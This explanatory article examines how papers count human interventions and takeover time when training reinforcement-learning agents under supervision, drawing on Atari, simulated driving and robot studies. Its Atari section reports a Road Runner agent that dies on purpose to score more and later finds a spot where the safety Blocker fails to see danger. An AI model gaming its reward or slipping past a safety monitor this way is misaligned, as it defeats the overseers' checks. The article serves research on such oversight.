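# Counting human interventions as a measure of supervision cost in reinforcement learning

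## How a human intervenes in training, and what can be counted

In intervention-based reinforcement learning, a person watches an artificial agent act during training and blocks or overrides actions that look dangerous or pointless. Researchers have applied it to Atari games, simulated cars and physical robots. Because the person's attention is scarce, papers report how much of it a method used, but they use different units: the number of times the person intervened, the share of steps under the person's control, or the person's time in minutes or hours. The same training run can appear to need little supervision in one unit and a lot in another.

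### Agents, rewards and the price of an error

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns how to act from the results of its own actions. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment (a game, a simulator or the physical world) then changes and returns a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, such as one drive to a destination. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.

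The aim of training is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A value function estimates this sum in advance. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Braking behind a stopped lorry may earn no immediate reward and still have a high value, because hitting the lorry would end the trip.

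In basic reinforcement learning, an agent forms its value estimates by trying actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment to plan with will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad outcome. In a simulator, these failures do little harm because a wrecked car can be reset. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that every real-world attempt takes time, equipment, energy and often human effort, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

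Training in simulation and moving the finished policy to the real world avoids some of this. Saunders and colleagues doubted that it would be enough, because nobody can simulate people accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks involving people. Starting from a policy that imitates a human also helps, but any departure from the human's behaviour can still be unsafe. A person therefore watches the agent during training.

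### One step under supervision

Suppose a simulated car is heading for a traffic cone. The agent reads the state and proposes keeping the wheel straight and the speed constant. The car carries out this action unless the person steers left, in which case it carries out the person's action instead. The car moves, the state changes, and the software stores the step for training.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, express the person's decision as an indicator I, which equals 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. The executed action is then

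a = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_agent

One of the two terms is always zero, so the formula describes a switch and never a blend of the two actions.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025) applies only the human's action during an intervention but also records the action the agent proposed, so that the learning algorithm can compare what the person did with what the agent would have done in the same state. *I3L* (Ai, Luey et al., 2026), a system for correcting household robots, saves the executed command and the policy's proposal at every step, along with a binary label that marks whether the operator was in control. Most measures of supervision cost in this field are computed from a sequence of such labels.

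In this column, a 1 means that the person acted, but a 0 can mean either that the person judged the action acceptable or that they did not respond in time. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of an intervention as agreement with the agent. This is a reasonable working assumption, but at ten steps a second nobody inspects each proposed action separately, and Li and colleagues report that there is usually a lag between the faulty action and the human's response.

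A 1 does not always mark danger, either. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and were told to step in when its behaviour looked unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. Progress was lower just before their takeovers than elsewhere in the run. They were often rescuing a stalled robot rather than preventing a crash, but the indicator records a 1 in both cases.

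The control hardware can also affect the count. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor of a simulated quadrotor held down a joystick trigger to take control and released it to give control back. Ai and colleagues use touch-sensing handles with a short release delay, so that a brief loss of contact does not return control to the policy. Without the delay, one intervention could be counted as two if the supervisor's finger slipped.

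### Blocking, taking over, and who decides when

The formula covers two different jobs. A person who blocks an action stops it before it reaches the environment and substitutes a safe one. Saunders and colleagues supervised Atari agents this way, and also replaced the agent's reward with a penalty whenever they blocked an action. They chose disasters that a player can still avert at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise the threat and supply a safe action but did not have to play well.

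A human who takes over, rather than just blocking an action, controls the agent for a stretch, steering it out of trouble and showing it how to recover. Goecks and colleagues distinguish this from a full demonstration, in which the human performs the entire episode; an intervention covers only the part that needs correcting. Blocking applies to one action at a time, while a takeover can last for hundreds of steps, so the number of takeovers and the number of steps they occupy are separate quantities.

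In human-gated supervision, the human decides when control changes hands. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which presents a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, points out that the human must then monitor the robot continuously to know when to take over. In robot-gated supervision, the system asks for help when some criterion is met, so the human can in principle do other things between requests.

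Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show what the robot-gated version requires. It needs two tests:

- While the agent has control, a switch-to-human test looks at the state and the agent's proposed action. It cannot look at the human's action, because the human has not supplied one yet.
- Once the human has control, a continue-with-human test compares the human's action with the agent's proposal. When the squared distance between them falls to a set threshold or below, the human can stop.

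Their method learns the switch-to-human test from an initial period of human-gated training, so even here somebody has to watch at the start.

More recent systems automate more of the intervention process. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and overrides the policy with a recovery action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. That backstop works only if someone is ready to take over, so a supervisor may still have to be present even when the system makes nearly all the interventions itself.

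### Five numbers from one log

Suppose two people each supervise a human-gated training run of 10,000 steps at 10 steps a second, watching from beginning to end. This pace is realistic, since Li and colleagues' driving runs of 30,000 steps took about 50 minutes. Supervisor A takes control 40 times for 25 steps each, while Supervisor B takes control 10 times for 100 steps each.

| Measure | Calculation | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
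|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions | Times that I changes from 0 to 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Takeover steps | Sum of I over the run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Takeover rate | Takeover steps ÷ all steps | 10% | 10% |
| Hands-on time | Takeover steps ÷ steps per second | 100 s | 100 s |
| Attended time | All steps ÷ steps per second | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

An intervention, or takeover, is one unbroken stretch of human control, and it counts once however long it lasts. Ai and colleagues count interventions by summing (1 − Iₜ₋₁) · Iₜ over the steps of an episode, where Iₜ is 1 if the human is in control at step t and 0 otherwise, and adding one if the human is already in control at the start. The product equals 1 only at a step where control passes to the human. Takeover steps are the steps at which the human's action is executed. The number of takeover steps divided by the total number of steps is the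 takeover rate, which many papers call the intervention rate. The number of takeover steps divided by the number of steps per second is the hands-on time, during which the human controls the system. Attended time is all the time during which the person must watch and be ready to act, including hands-on time.

Four of the five rows match, but A intervened four times as often as B. Control switched between human and agent 80 times in A's run and 20 times in B's. If switching is tiring or slow, A's 15 minutes were harder than B's, and neither the takeover rate nor the two times can show this.

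The takeover rate depends on how long a supervisor chooses to keep control as well as on how often the agent goes wrong. Once B takes over, B keeps control for ten seconds, and all the steps in that time count toward the rate, even though the agent may well be proposing good actions by the sixth or seventh second. The rate is therefore not the share of the agent's proposals that a person would reject, as it would be if the person judged every step afresh.

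*AURA* (2026), which evaluates a system where human and machine share control of urban navigation, shows the trade-off in recorded rather than invented scenarios. It reports the percentage of time under human control separately from the frequency of takeovers, and it varies the assumed length of a takeover from 0.2 seconds, a single step of the system, to three seconds. Longer takeovers cover moments that would otherwise have triggered new ones, so takeovers become less frequent while the time under human control rises. The preferred setting depends on which of the two measures is used.

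In real training runs, the measures often move together, though not by the same amount. Over four rounds of correction and retraining on eight robot tasks, Ai and colleagues found that takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the fraction of frames under intervention by 69.5%, and takeover duration per episode by 72.0%. Because duration fell more than the count, these averages suggest that each takeover also became shorter, by roughly a quarter on average.

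### Small print in the calculation

Comparing such figures between papers is harder, because the definitions leave room for choices that the headline number doesn't show, such as how to average. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) divides human-controlled steps by episode length for each episode, but for its headline figure it pools the steps of the latest five episodes before dividing. If an episode of 100 steps and another of 900 each have 50 human-controlled steps, their separate rates are 50% and 5.6%, which average to about 28%, while pooling gives 10%. Ai and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, averaging over episodes for their main results and pooling steps when they compare operators. Because of such differences, Gao and colleagues ask for a stated denominator with every intervention rate.

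The takeover rate also depends on how short takeovers are treated. For their main results, Ai and colleagues drop takeovers of fewer than 15 frames, which is half a second at the 30 frames a second of their simulated tasks, but keep those frames in the denominator. A 15-step minimum would not change the figures for A or B. A third supervisor who took over 100 times for 10 steps each would also have 1,000 takeover steps and a rate of 10%, but with the minimum would appear never to have intervened.

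The name of a measure can also mislead. *UniIntervene* aims to minimise the "number of human interventions", but the indicator in its objective is 0 or 1 at each step. If it stays at 1 for as long as the human has control, the objective penalises each takeover step rather than each takeover, and A and B receive the same total penalty before any discounting.

Attended time cannot be calculated from the column of zeros and ones. For A and B it equals the length of the run only because both had to watch throughout. If the agent improves and A needs to take over 4 times instead of 40, still for 25 steps each, the takeover rate drops to 1% and hands-on time to 10 seconds, but attended time remains 1,000 seconds. Under robot-gated supervision attended time could drop too, but to measure by how much, the researchers would have to record when the person was actually free to leave. Ai and colleagues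 state that their figures cover active takeover, that their operators kept supervising the rest of the time, and that they leave total operator time to future work. Resets and repairs between episodes take additional time.

A study of supervision would ideally report the whole burden on the person, which includes watching, switching, controlling and mental strain. For A and B, the log shows a fourfold difference or none, depending on the row. Which of these numbers, if any, measures the burden?

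## Blocked actions in Atari games and the hours behind them

Saunders and colleagues published figures for both interventions and hours in their 2017 experiment, so the two can be compared directly. In their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a person first blocks an agent's dangerous actions, and a classifier trained on those decisions then takes over the blocking. In Pong, the person blocked about 120 actions over more than four hours. If some of those blocks were consecutive, there were fewer separate interventions than blocked actions.

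### Three games with invented catastrophes

HIRL was meant to let an agent learn without a single catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues use that word for any action the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner car may drive slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Atari games contain nothing comparable, since researchers let agents lose millions of lives in practice, so the team declared one outcome in each game to be catastrophic:

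- In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. The ordinary game has no such rule.
- In Space Invaders, where the player fires at aliens from behind defensive barriers, the agent must not shoot its own barriers.
- In Road Runner, a chase, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1. It usually loses one by touching the Coyote that pursues it, which it can easily avoid by running away.

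Two of the four authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, acted as overseers and slowed the games down enough to check every frame. This phase lasted 4.5 hours according to the paper's description of the method, but four hours according to its abstract and cost calculation. Because both overseers had helped design the experiment, they knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe, and someone new to the task might have been slower.

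### Handing over to the Blocker

During the oversight phase, the software stored every state and proposed action with a label that recorded whether the human had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then paused the game and trained the Blocker on these labels. The Blocker is a neural network that takes the game image and the proposed action and returns a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the action if

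score(s, a) > threshold

With a low threshold, the Blocker also stops many harmless actions, and enough of these false blocks can prevent the agent from learning the game. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but lets some catastrophes through. Saunders and colleagues considered a missed catastrophe much worse than a false block, so their procedure was to start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent could learn.

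The Blocker also had to replace each blocked action with a safe one. Training it to copy the human's replacements would have made the learning problem harder, so the team used simple rules. The replacement was always "up" in Pong and the agent's own move without the shot in Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the action with the lowest danger score was always available.

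At this point the human stopped supervising. The Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at normal speed, and in this design it stays in place permanently.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the team attached it to other agents, including one it had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not reach the goal of zero.

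Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying. A well-timed death sends it back to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying on purpose, and deaths were rare at first. But after 16 million frames, the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

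Saunders and colleagues found the new trick by inspecting videos. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Nobody blocked an action during those 20 minutes, so they add nothing to the count of interventions or to hands-on time. The team also cleaned the Space Invaders labels by hand, reviewing whole episodes and picking out frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human's label.

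*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same shift in robotics, where takeovers can become less frequent while total oversight grows, because the effort moves into labelling, audits and maintaining automatic checkers.

### What 120 blocks cost

To estimate how much human time their scheme needs, Saunders and colleagues start from the number of observations the person must check. An observation here is one state together with the action the agent proposes in it. If C is the total human time, t_human the average time per observation and N_all the number of observations, then

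C = t_human × N_all

The Blocker cannot learn from safe observations alone. It needs some number of catastrophic ones, N_cat, and while the person waits for these to turn up, the agent produces many safe ones. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the number of all observations divided by the number of catastrophic ones. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and the formula becomes

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation on average, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the training set contained 120 catastrophic ones:

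C = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s ≈ 4.4 hours

At the same pace, reviewing the 120 blocked actions takes 120 × 0.8 = 96 seconds. The person spent the other 99.4% of the time looking at about 19,800 harmless actions and letting them pass. A block may take longer than the average observation, since the person has to react as well as look, but even at eight seconds each, the blocks would total only 16 minutes.

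Dividing the formula by N_cat gives the human time per blocked action, which is t_human × ρ. This time depends on how fast the person can check an action and how rare dangerous actions are. For the Pong run, it is about 2 minutes 13 seconds.

The value of ρ rose from 166 to around 100,000 after about 200,000 frames, by which time the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues ask what would have happened if they had started with an agent already trained in a similar environment to avoid such zones. The Blocker would still have needed its 120 examples.

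| | Untrained agent | Agent that already avoids the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Time per observation | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Observations per catastrophic one (ρ) | 166 | 100,000 |
| Blocked actions | 120 | 120 |
| Time on the blocked actions alone | 96 s | 96 s |
| Total human time | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| Human time per blocked action | 2 min 13 s | 22 hours |

The figure of 111 days, which Saunders and colleagues round to 110, is for round-the-clock supervision. In eight-hour shifts, the same supervision would take 333 working days, even though the rule is as simple as "keep away from the bottom of the screen".

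Each intervention therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. The share of blocked actions falls from 0.6% to 0.001%, but the person still checks every action. Someone overseeing the safer agent would block about one action every three shifts. If the aim is to collect a fixed number of examples, the hours grow in proportion to ρ. If the aim is to keep a whole training run safe, the hours are t_human times the length of the run, regardless of ρ.

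This effect occurred in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 70 hours of labelling to collect examples from all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right. That is easy in a simulator, but someone would have to move a physical robot.

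Even if a person checked each observation in a tenth of a second, which Saunders and colleagues consider the human limit, the 111 days of checking would only fall to 14. Agents that learn from less data can make the problem worse, because they stop attempting catastrophes sooner and leave the Blocker with fewer examples. The team therefore suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, under supervision. They also suggested letting the human take breaks while the agent is far from danger, which requires a system that reliably calls the person back when needed.

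### Catastrophes that come late

In all three games, the event declared a catastrophe can happen from the first minutes of play. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the labour would have increased by orders of magnitude if the overseers had needed to wait until the Road Runner agent reached Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues' most extreme case is Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a series of rooms, some with ledges. If the catastrophe is walking off a ledge to one's death, a person would have to watch until the agent had reached every room with a ledge, which might have taken the agents of 2017 100 million frames. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more. At a tenth of a second per frame, it would take 116 days without a break, or 347 eight-hour shifts. At the Pong pace, it would take about two and a half years without a break. An agent that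 explored faster would reduce these figures. They are estimates for one scheme and one generation of agents, and nobody carried out the experiment.

In a shorter version of the paper from 2018, Saunders and colleagues estimate how much time the Blocker saved in Space Invaders. A person took four hours to label about 40,000 frames, and they calculate that supervising all 5 million frames of training at this rate would have taken 125 hours. But four hours for 40,000 frames is 0.36 seconds per frame, which gives 500 hours for 5 million frames. The lower figure would fit if the person had to check only the frames on which the agent chose an action, which was every fourth frame. The Blocker saved a lot of supervision time either way, but the estimate changes by a factor of four depending on which frames are counted.

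The saving also assumes that the human can permanently stop watching. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a full handover may be impossible in many domains. If the agent meets some situations only late in training, either the human must watch the whole time or the system must detect the new situation and bring the human back.

### Why the agent kept trying

Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalties would eventually teach an agent to stop attempting catastrophic actions. After the initial period of human blocking, their comparison agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing prevented the catastrophe from happening. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer than without oversight, but the rate never settled at zero.

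There were two possible explanations. The Pong agent samples its actions from the probabilities in its policy, so it might sometimes pick a bad action by chance. It might also be subject to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of the penalty, so it can gradually forget to avoid the zone and try to enter it again.

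To separate the two, the team counted how many catastrophes the HIRL agent attempted per episode of Pong, with learning on or off, and with the agent either drawing its actions at random or always taking the most probable one. Standard errors are in brackets.

| How the agent picks its action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
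| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Forgetting explains the agent's continued attempts at the forbidden action better than chance alone does. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of that action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Always taking the most probable action would have ended the attempts if they were due only to chance, but with learning on, it made them more frequent, at about one in 13 episodes. The rate fell only when the team switched learning off, and it reached zero when they also removed the random draws.

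Protection therefore has to last as long as the learning does, so the Blocker stays in place after the human leaves. Its blocks continue to accumulate in the log. Each block in Pong represented more than two minutes of a person's time before the handover and none afterwards. If the researchers lower the threshold, false alarms can sharply increase the number of blocks without anybody doing more work. The Pong Blocker also worked on several agents, so the blocks in all those runs depend on the same four or so hours of human oversight. Adding the human's blocks to the Blocker's therefore gives a total that is meaningless as a measure of human effort.

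After the handover, the person still has to check that the Blocker works, as the team did when it watched the Road Runner videos. The block count is a poor guide to that work, because the Blocker failed by letting through actions it should have blocked.

### Agents that predict before they act

Two later projects combined the Blocker with a model-based agent, which learns to predict how its environment will respond and can use those predictions to test actions before taking them.

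In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used two small grid worlds, one with a fire to avoid and one with water. A human blocked unsafe moves through a web page for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker took over. During the human's phase, a planner chose the agent's moves by comparing random action sequences in the learned model. Prakash and colleagues expected this to give the Blocker a better range of examples than an ordinary learning agent would.

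In the water world, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the planner judged 89% of test cases correctly, against 78% for one trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent. With 2,000 steps from the ordinary agent, accuracy reached only 86%, which suggests that the planner roughly halved the labelling needed for that level of accuracy. The gain came from fewer false blocks. Averaged over the four sizes of training set, the Blocker caught 98% of the truly dangerous actions when trained on the planner's data and 98.5% when trained on the ordinary agent's, although Prakash and colleagues write that the planner's data gave the higher average.

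With the 1,000-step Blocker, the complete system caused 7 catastrophes in the fire world and 22 in the water world, while an ordinary agent with a Blocker caused 54 and 157. Prakash and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce human time, but they report that time in steps, not hours. They fixed the human phase at 1,000 steps for this comparison, so it shows that the system is safer for a given amount of labelling, but not that it needs less human time.

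Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prediction to block dangerous actions sooner. HIRL's Blocker judges only the next action, which is too late if the agent has built up momentum. In one of their simulated tasks, a puck at full speed needs about a dozen steps to stop. Their system, MBHI, predicts several steps ahead under the agent's current policy, and four Blockers rate the predicted states. If the average danger rating at any step exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and finds a safer action. With MBHI, there were almost no catastrophes in the puck tasks, including the one with the slow-stopping puck, where an adapted version of HIRL could not reliably prevent them.

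The main results of MBHI are catastrophe counts and learning curves, but in an appendix Xu and colleagues apply the HIRL formula and report human time. Each label took about a tenth of a second, because the overseer only had to see whether the agent had hit an obstacle. The oversight phase lasted about three hours for the puck tasks and a simulated robot arm, and about five hours for a simulated four-legged walker. At that labeling speed, three hours is about 108,000 labels, more than five times as many as in the Pong run.

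They also took steps to keep ρ low. During the human's phase, they hid the penalties from the agent so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and they sometimes started it next to an obstacle. Both steps save labelling time by making the agent attempt dangerous actions more often. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical machine the overseer would have to catch every extra attempt.

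### Automated interventions since 2025

Recent work in robotics has continued to move interventions from people to software, and the systems now tend to correct the robot as well as stop it. Supervision is still mostly measured as a share of steps. Cai and colleagues, whose system learns when to ask for help, evaluated that decision using a trained program in place of the human expert. This let them query the expert in every state, but it meant they had no human hours to report.

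In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to remove the need for constant vigilance. Their system, AutoSERL, uses fixed rules instead of a trained Blocker. A person demonstrates the task once. During training, the software guides the robot arm back towards the demonstrated path when it strays more than two centimetres, and replays part of the demonstration when the arm gets stuck. People still choose two recovery points on the path beforehand and label the rewards by hand during training, but a count of human interventions would include neither task.

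*UniIntervene* is closer to HIRL because its recovery module learns from earlier intervention episodes. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, it lowered the human-controlled share of steps from 34.3% to 14.6%. The abstract describes this as a 57% reduction in "human interventions", though this figure also counts steps.

In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, the gap between automated and human intervention is much wider. Averaged over five tasks, interventions controlled 56.04% of training steps, but humans controlled only 0.77%, so the intervention rate depends heavily on whether automated interventions count. AutoSERL, also included in the comparison, needed human control for between 0.10% and 33.55% of steps depending on the task, so automation that replaces the operator on one task may not do so on another.

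The longest of these training runs, in which the robot learned to transfer a ring, took about 131 minutes and 82,000 steps. A human controlled 0.30% of the steps, which is roughly 24 seconds. *UniIntervene++* does not report how long anybody watched. If a person had to stay at the controls as a backstop for the whole run, they were on duty for more than 300 times as long as they were in control.

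## Takeover steps and takeover rates in simulated driving

Studies of simulated driving usually report supervision as takeover steps and a takeover rate. Many use the same simulator, MetaDrive, and closely related methods, but their figures are still hard to compare. One of these methods, HACO, has a test success rate of 83% in one paper and 14% in another.

### The MetaDrive task and the supervisor's job

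MetaDrive assembles road maps automatically from pieces such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, then adds traffic, cones and warning triangles. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes, and an episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination. The agent receives a list of numbers instead of a camera image. The list includes the car's speed and heading, directions to the destination and 240 distance readings of the car's surroundings.

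Li and colleagues trained their agents on 50 scenes and tested them on 50 others, and Peng and colleagues used the same split. Nobody intervenes during the tests, which is essential for judging the agent, because in training a good supervisor can get even an agent that drives badly to its destination.

In Li and colleagues' set-up, the supervisor sits with both hands on a steering wheel, presses a paddle beside it to take over, and then drives with the wheel and pedals. Peng and colleagues tried a wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard, each with a button for taking over. Their five supervisors were students with driving licences and video-game experience, who practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes. The researchers told them to intervene when the car seemed to be in danger, broke a traffic rule or did something they would not have done themselves.

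The instructions also advised supervisors to drive the first one or two episodes entirely themselves. An episode lasts about 300 steps, judging by the human driving that Peng and colleagues recorded, so this adds perhaps 300 to 600 takeover steps before the agent has had a chance to make a mistake. That addition hardly matters in a run of 40,000 steps but can be a noticeable part of the total in a run of 10,000.

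### Fourteen minutes of driving in a fifty-minute run

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an agent without any reward. Wherever the human overruled the agent, HACO raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers the estimated value of the agent's action. The agent learns to prefer actions with high values while varying its behaviour enough to explore. HACO also penalises the agent for triggering takeovers.

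Li and colleagues ran HACO three times with a human supervisor. On average, the human controlled 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, a takeover rate of 28%. Each run had about 30 safety violations, and the trained agents succeeded in 83% of test episodes.

MetaDrive normally runs at 10 steps a second, so the takeover steps can be converted to time:

hands-on time = 8,316 ÷ 10 ≈ 832 s ≈ 14 minutes

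attended time = 30,000 ÷ 10 = 3,000 s = 50 minutes

The second figure matches the duration Li and colleagues report. The supervisor drove for 14 minutes and watched for the other 36, ready to take over. The paper does not count separate interventions, so it is unknown how often the supervisor took over.

This conversion holds only for simulators that run at 10 steps a second, as MetaDrive does. Peng and colleagues also trained an agent in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which ran at 30 steps a second, so their supervisor's 1,200 takeover steps lasted about 40 seconds. The same number of steps in MetaDrive would have lasted two minutes.

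Li and colleagues compare HACO, which had 50 minutes of human supervision, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learned from rewards without a supervisor. SAC reached a similar test success rate, 82%, but had about 2,770 safety violations in training. HACO had roughly a hundredth as many, mostly because its training was 33 times shorter, but its rate was also lower, at 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps compared with 2.8 for SAC. The SAC average includes the later part of a long run, when the agent had presumably learned to drive better, so the gap early in training may have been wider.

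### Four methods and their takeover rates

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) comes from an overlapping group of researchers and also dispenses with rewards. The paper by Peng and colleagues has been on the arXiv preprint server since February 2025, but PVP first appeared in volume 36 of the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so it is older than that date suggests. During a takeover, PVP sets a target value of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action the agent proposed. It then spreads these values to other situations with the usual learning update, minus the reward:

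Q(s, a) ← γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action gains value if it leads towards states where highly valued actions are available, even if no human demonstrated it. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so PVP draws half of each training batch from human-controlled steps so that the agent doesn't forget them.

Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HACO and two imitation methods, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) and intervention weighted regression (IWR). HG-DAgger trains the agent to copy what the human does during takeovers. IWR does the same but gives those examples extra weight. A person supervised every run with a keyboard.

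| Method | Human-controlled steps | All steps | Takeover rate | Safety violations in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 85.7% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 13.9% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 79% | 52 | 46.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 76% | 56 | 4.5% |

PVP did better than HACO in every column where they differ. At 10 steps a second, PVP's supervisor drove for 24 minutes and HACO's for 32. Attended time was about 67 minutes for both because the researchers fixed the length of the runs.

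The violations in this table can't be compared with the 30 that Li and colleagues report. Li and colleagues counted collisions with vehicles and obstacles, while Peng and colleagues also counted contact with the pavement, adding one violation for every time step it lasted. By this stricter count, a person driving alone for 30,000 steps had 39 violations.

The extremely high rates for IWR and HG-DAgger probably include human driving that was not supervision. Both methods need to start from a policy that can already drive at a basic level. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they first trained both on 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, because 10,000 and 20,000 were too few. They then added four rounds of 5,000 supervised steps.

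Peng and colleagues do not state whether their totals include such a recording. They did use Li and colleagues' code, though, and they had a 30,000-step recording, which they used for another baseline. The totals fit as well: 45,000 is 30,000 plus three rounds of 5,000, and 51,000 is close to 30,000 plus four. If the recording is included, removing it changes the rates considerably:

| Method | Human steps without the recording | Supervised steps | Takeover rate |
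|---|---|---|---|
| IWR | 5,800 | 15,000 | 39% |
| HG-DAgger | 9,000 | 21,000 | 43% |

These rates are close to PVP's 37%. The recording still took a person 50 minutes of driving, which a fair account of human effort should include. Those 50 minutes should be listed separately from the takeovers because the driver was not supervising an agent or switching in and out of control.

### More human steps and a better driver in CARLA

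Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator than MetaDrive. The agent received a bird's-eye image instead of a list of measurements, and the human supervisor used a steering wheel. They trained and tested the agents in the same virtual town, on routes with varying starting points and lengths, so the test required less generalisation than the one in MetaDrive. They trained every method for 24,000 steps.

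| Method | Human-controlled steps | Share of all steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 28% | 73% |
| IWR | 5,700 | 24% | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 28% | 47% |
| HACO | 4,800 | 20% | 40% |

HACO used the fewest human steps of the methods here, and PVP used among the most. At 10 steps a second, the PVP supervisor drove for 11 minutes and the HACO supervisor for 8. But PVP produced a much better driver, and HACO might have needed thousands more human steps to reach the same 73%, or might never have reached it.

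The success rates are also less precise than they look. All are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which would be consistent with 15 test drives per agent. HACO would then have succeeded in 6 of 15 drives and PVP in 11 of 15 on average. Only PVP's result includes a standard deviation.

Human effort can be compared fairly only between methods that achieve the same result. A supervisor can reduce the takeover rate to zero by never intervening, but this harms the agent's training and the car's safety. For a fair comparison, researchers would choose a target, such as 80% test success with no more than 30 safety violations in training, and report how much human control and attended time each method needed to reach it. No such target is necessary if one method is better on effort, performance and safety, as PVP was against HACO in MetaDrive. The comparison between PVP and IWR is less clear even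 in MetaDrive, because PVP needed fewer human steps and drove better but had more violations. The CARLA comparison has no violation counts, so it cannot show which method was safer.

Limiting human control may also save effort but worsen the result. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) presents a system that learns from human driving and predicts when a person would take over. Its developers tested different caps on the number of frames of human intervention. With a cap of 1,500, performance dropped markedly, possibly below that of their baseline, an older driving model. They suggest that the system had too little human data to predict takeovers correctly, since the interventions in their dataset averaged 2,000 to 3,000 frames.

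### Why HACO scored 83% and then 14%

Peng and colleagues trained HACO for 40,000 steps, compared with 30,000 in the original study, so a lack of training cannot explain its poor result. The test also seems unchanged, because Peng and colleagues' table exactly repeats Li and colleagues' results for SAC and several other unsupervised methods. Peng and colleagues evidently considered the two benchmarks equivalent.

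Their own explanation is the control device. With a gamepad, supervisors tend to push the stick as far as it will go, and HACO has no limit on the values it learns from such extreme actions. An appendix gives results for all three devices:

| Device | HACO takeover rate | HACO test success | PVP takeover rate | PVP test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
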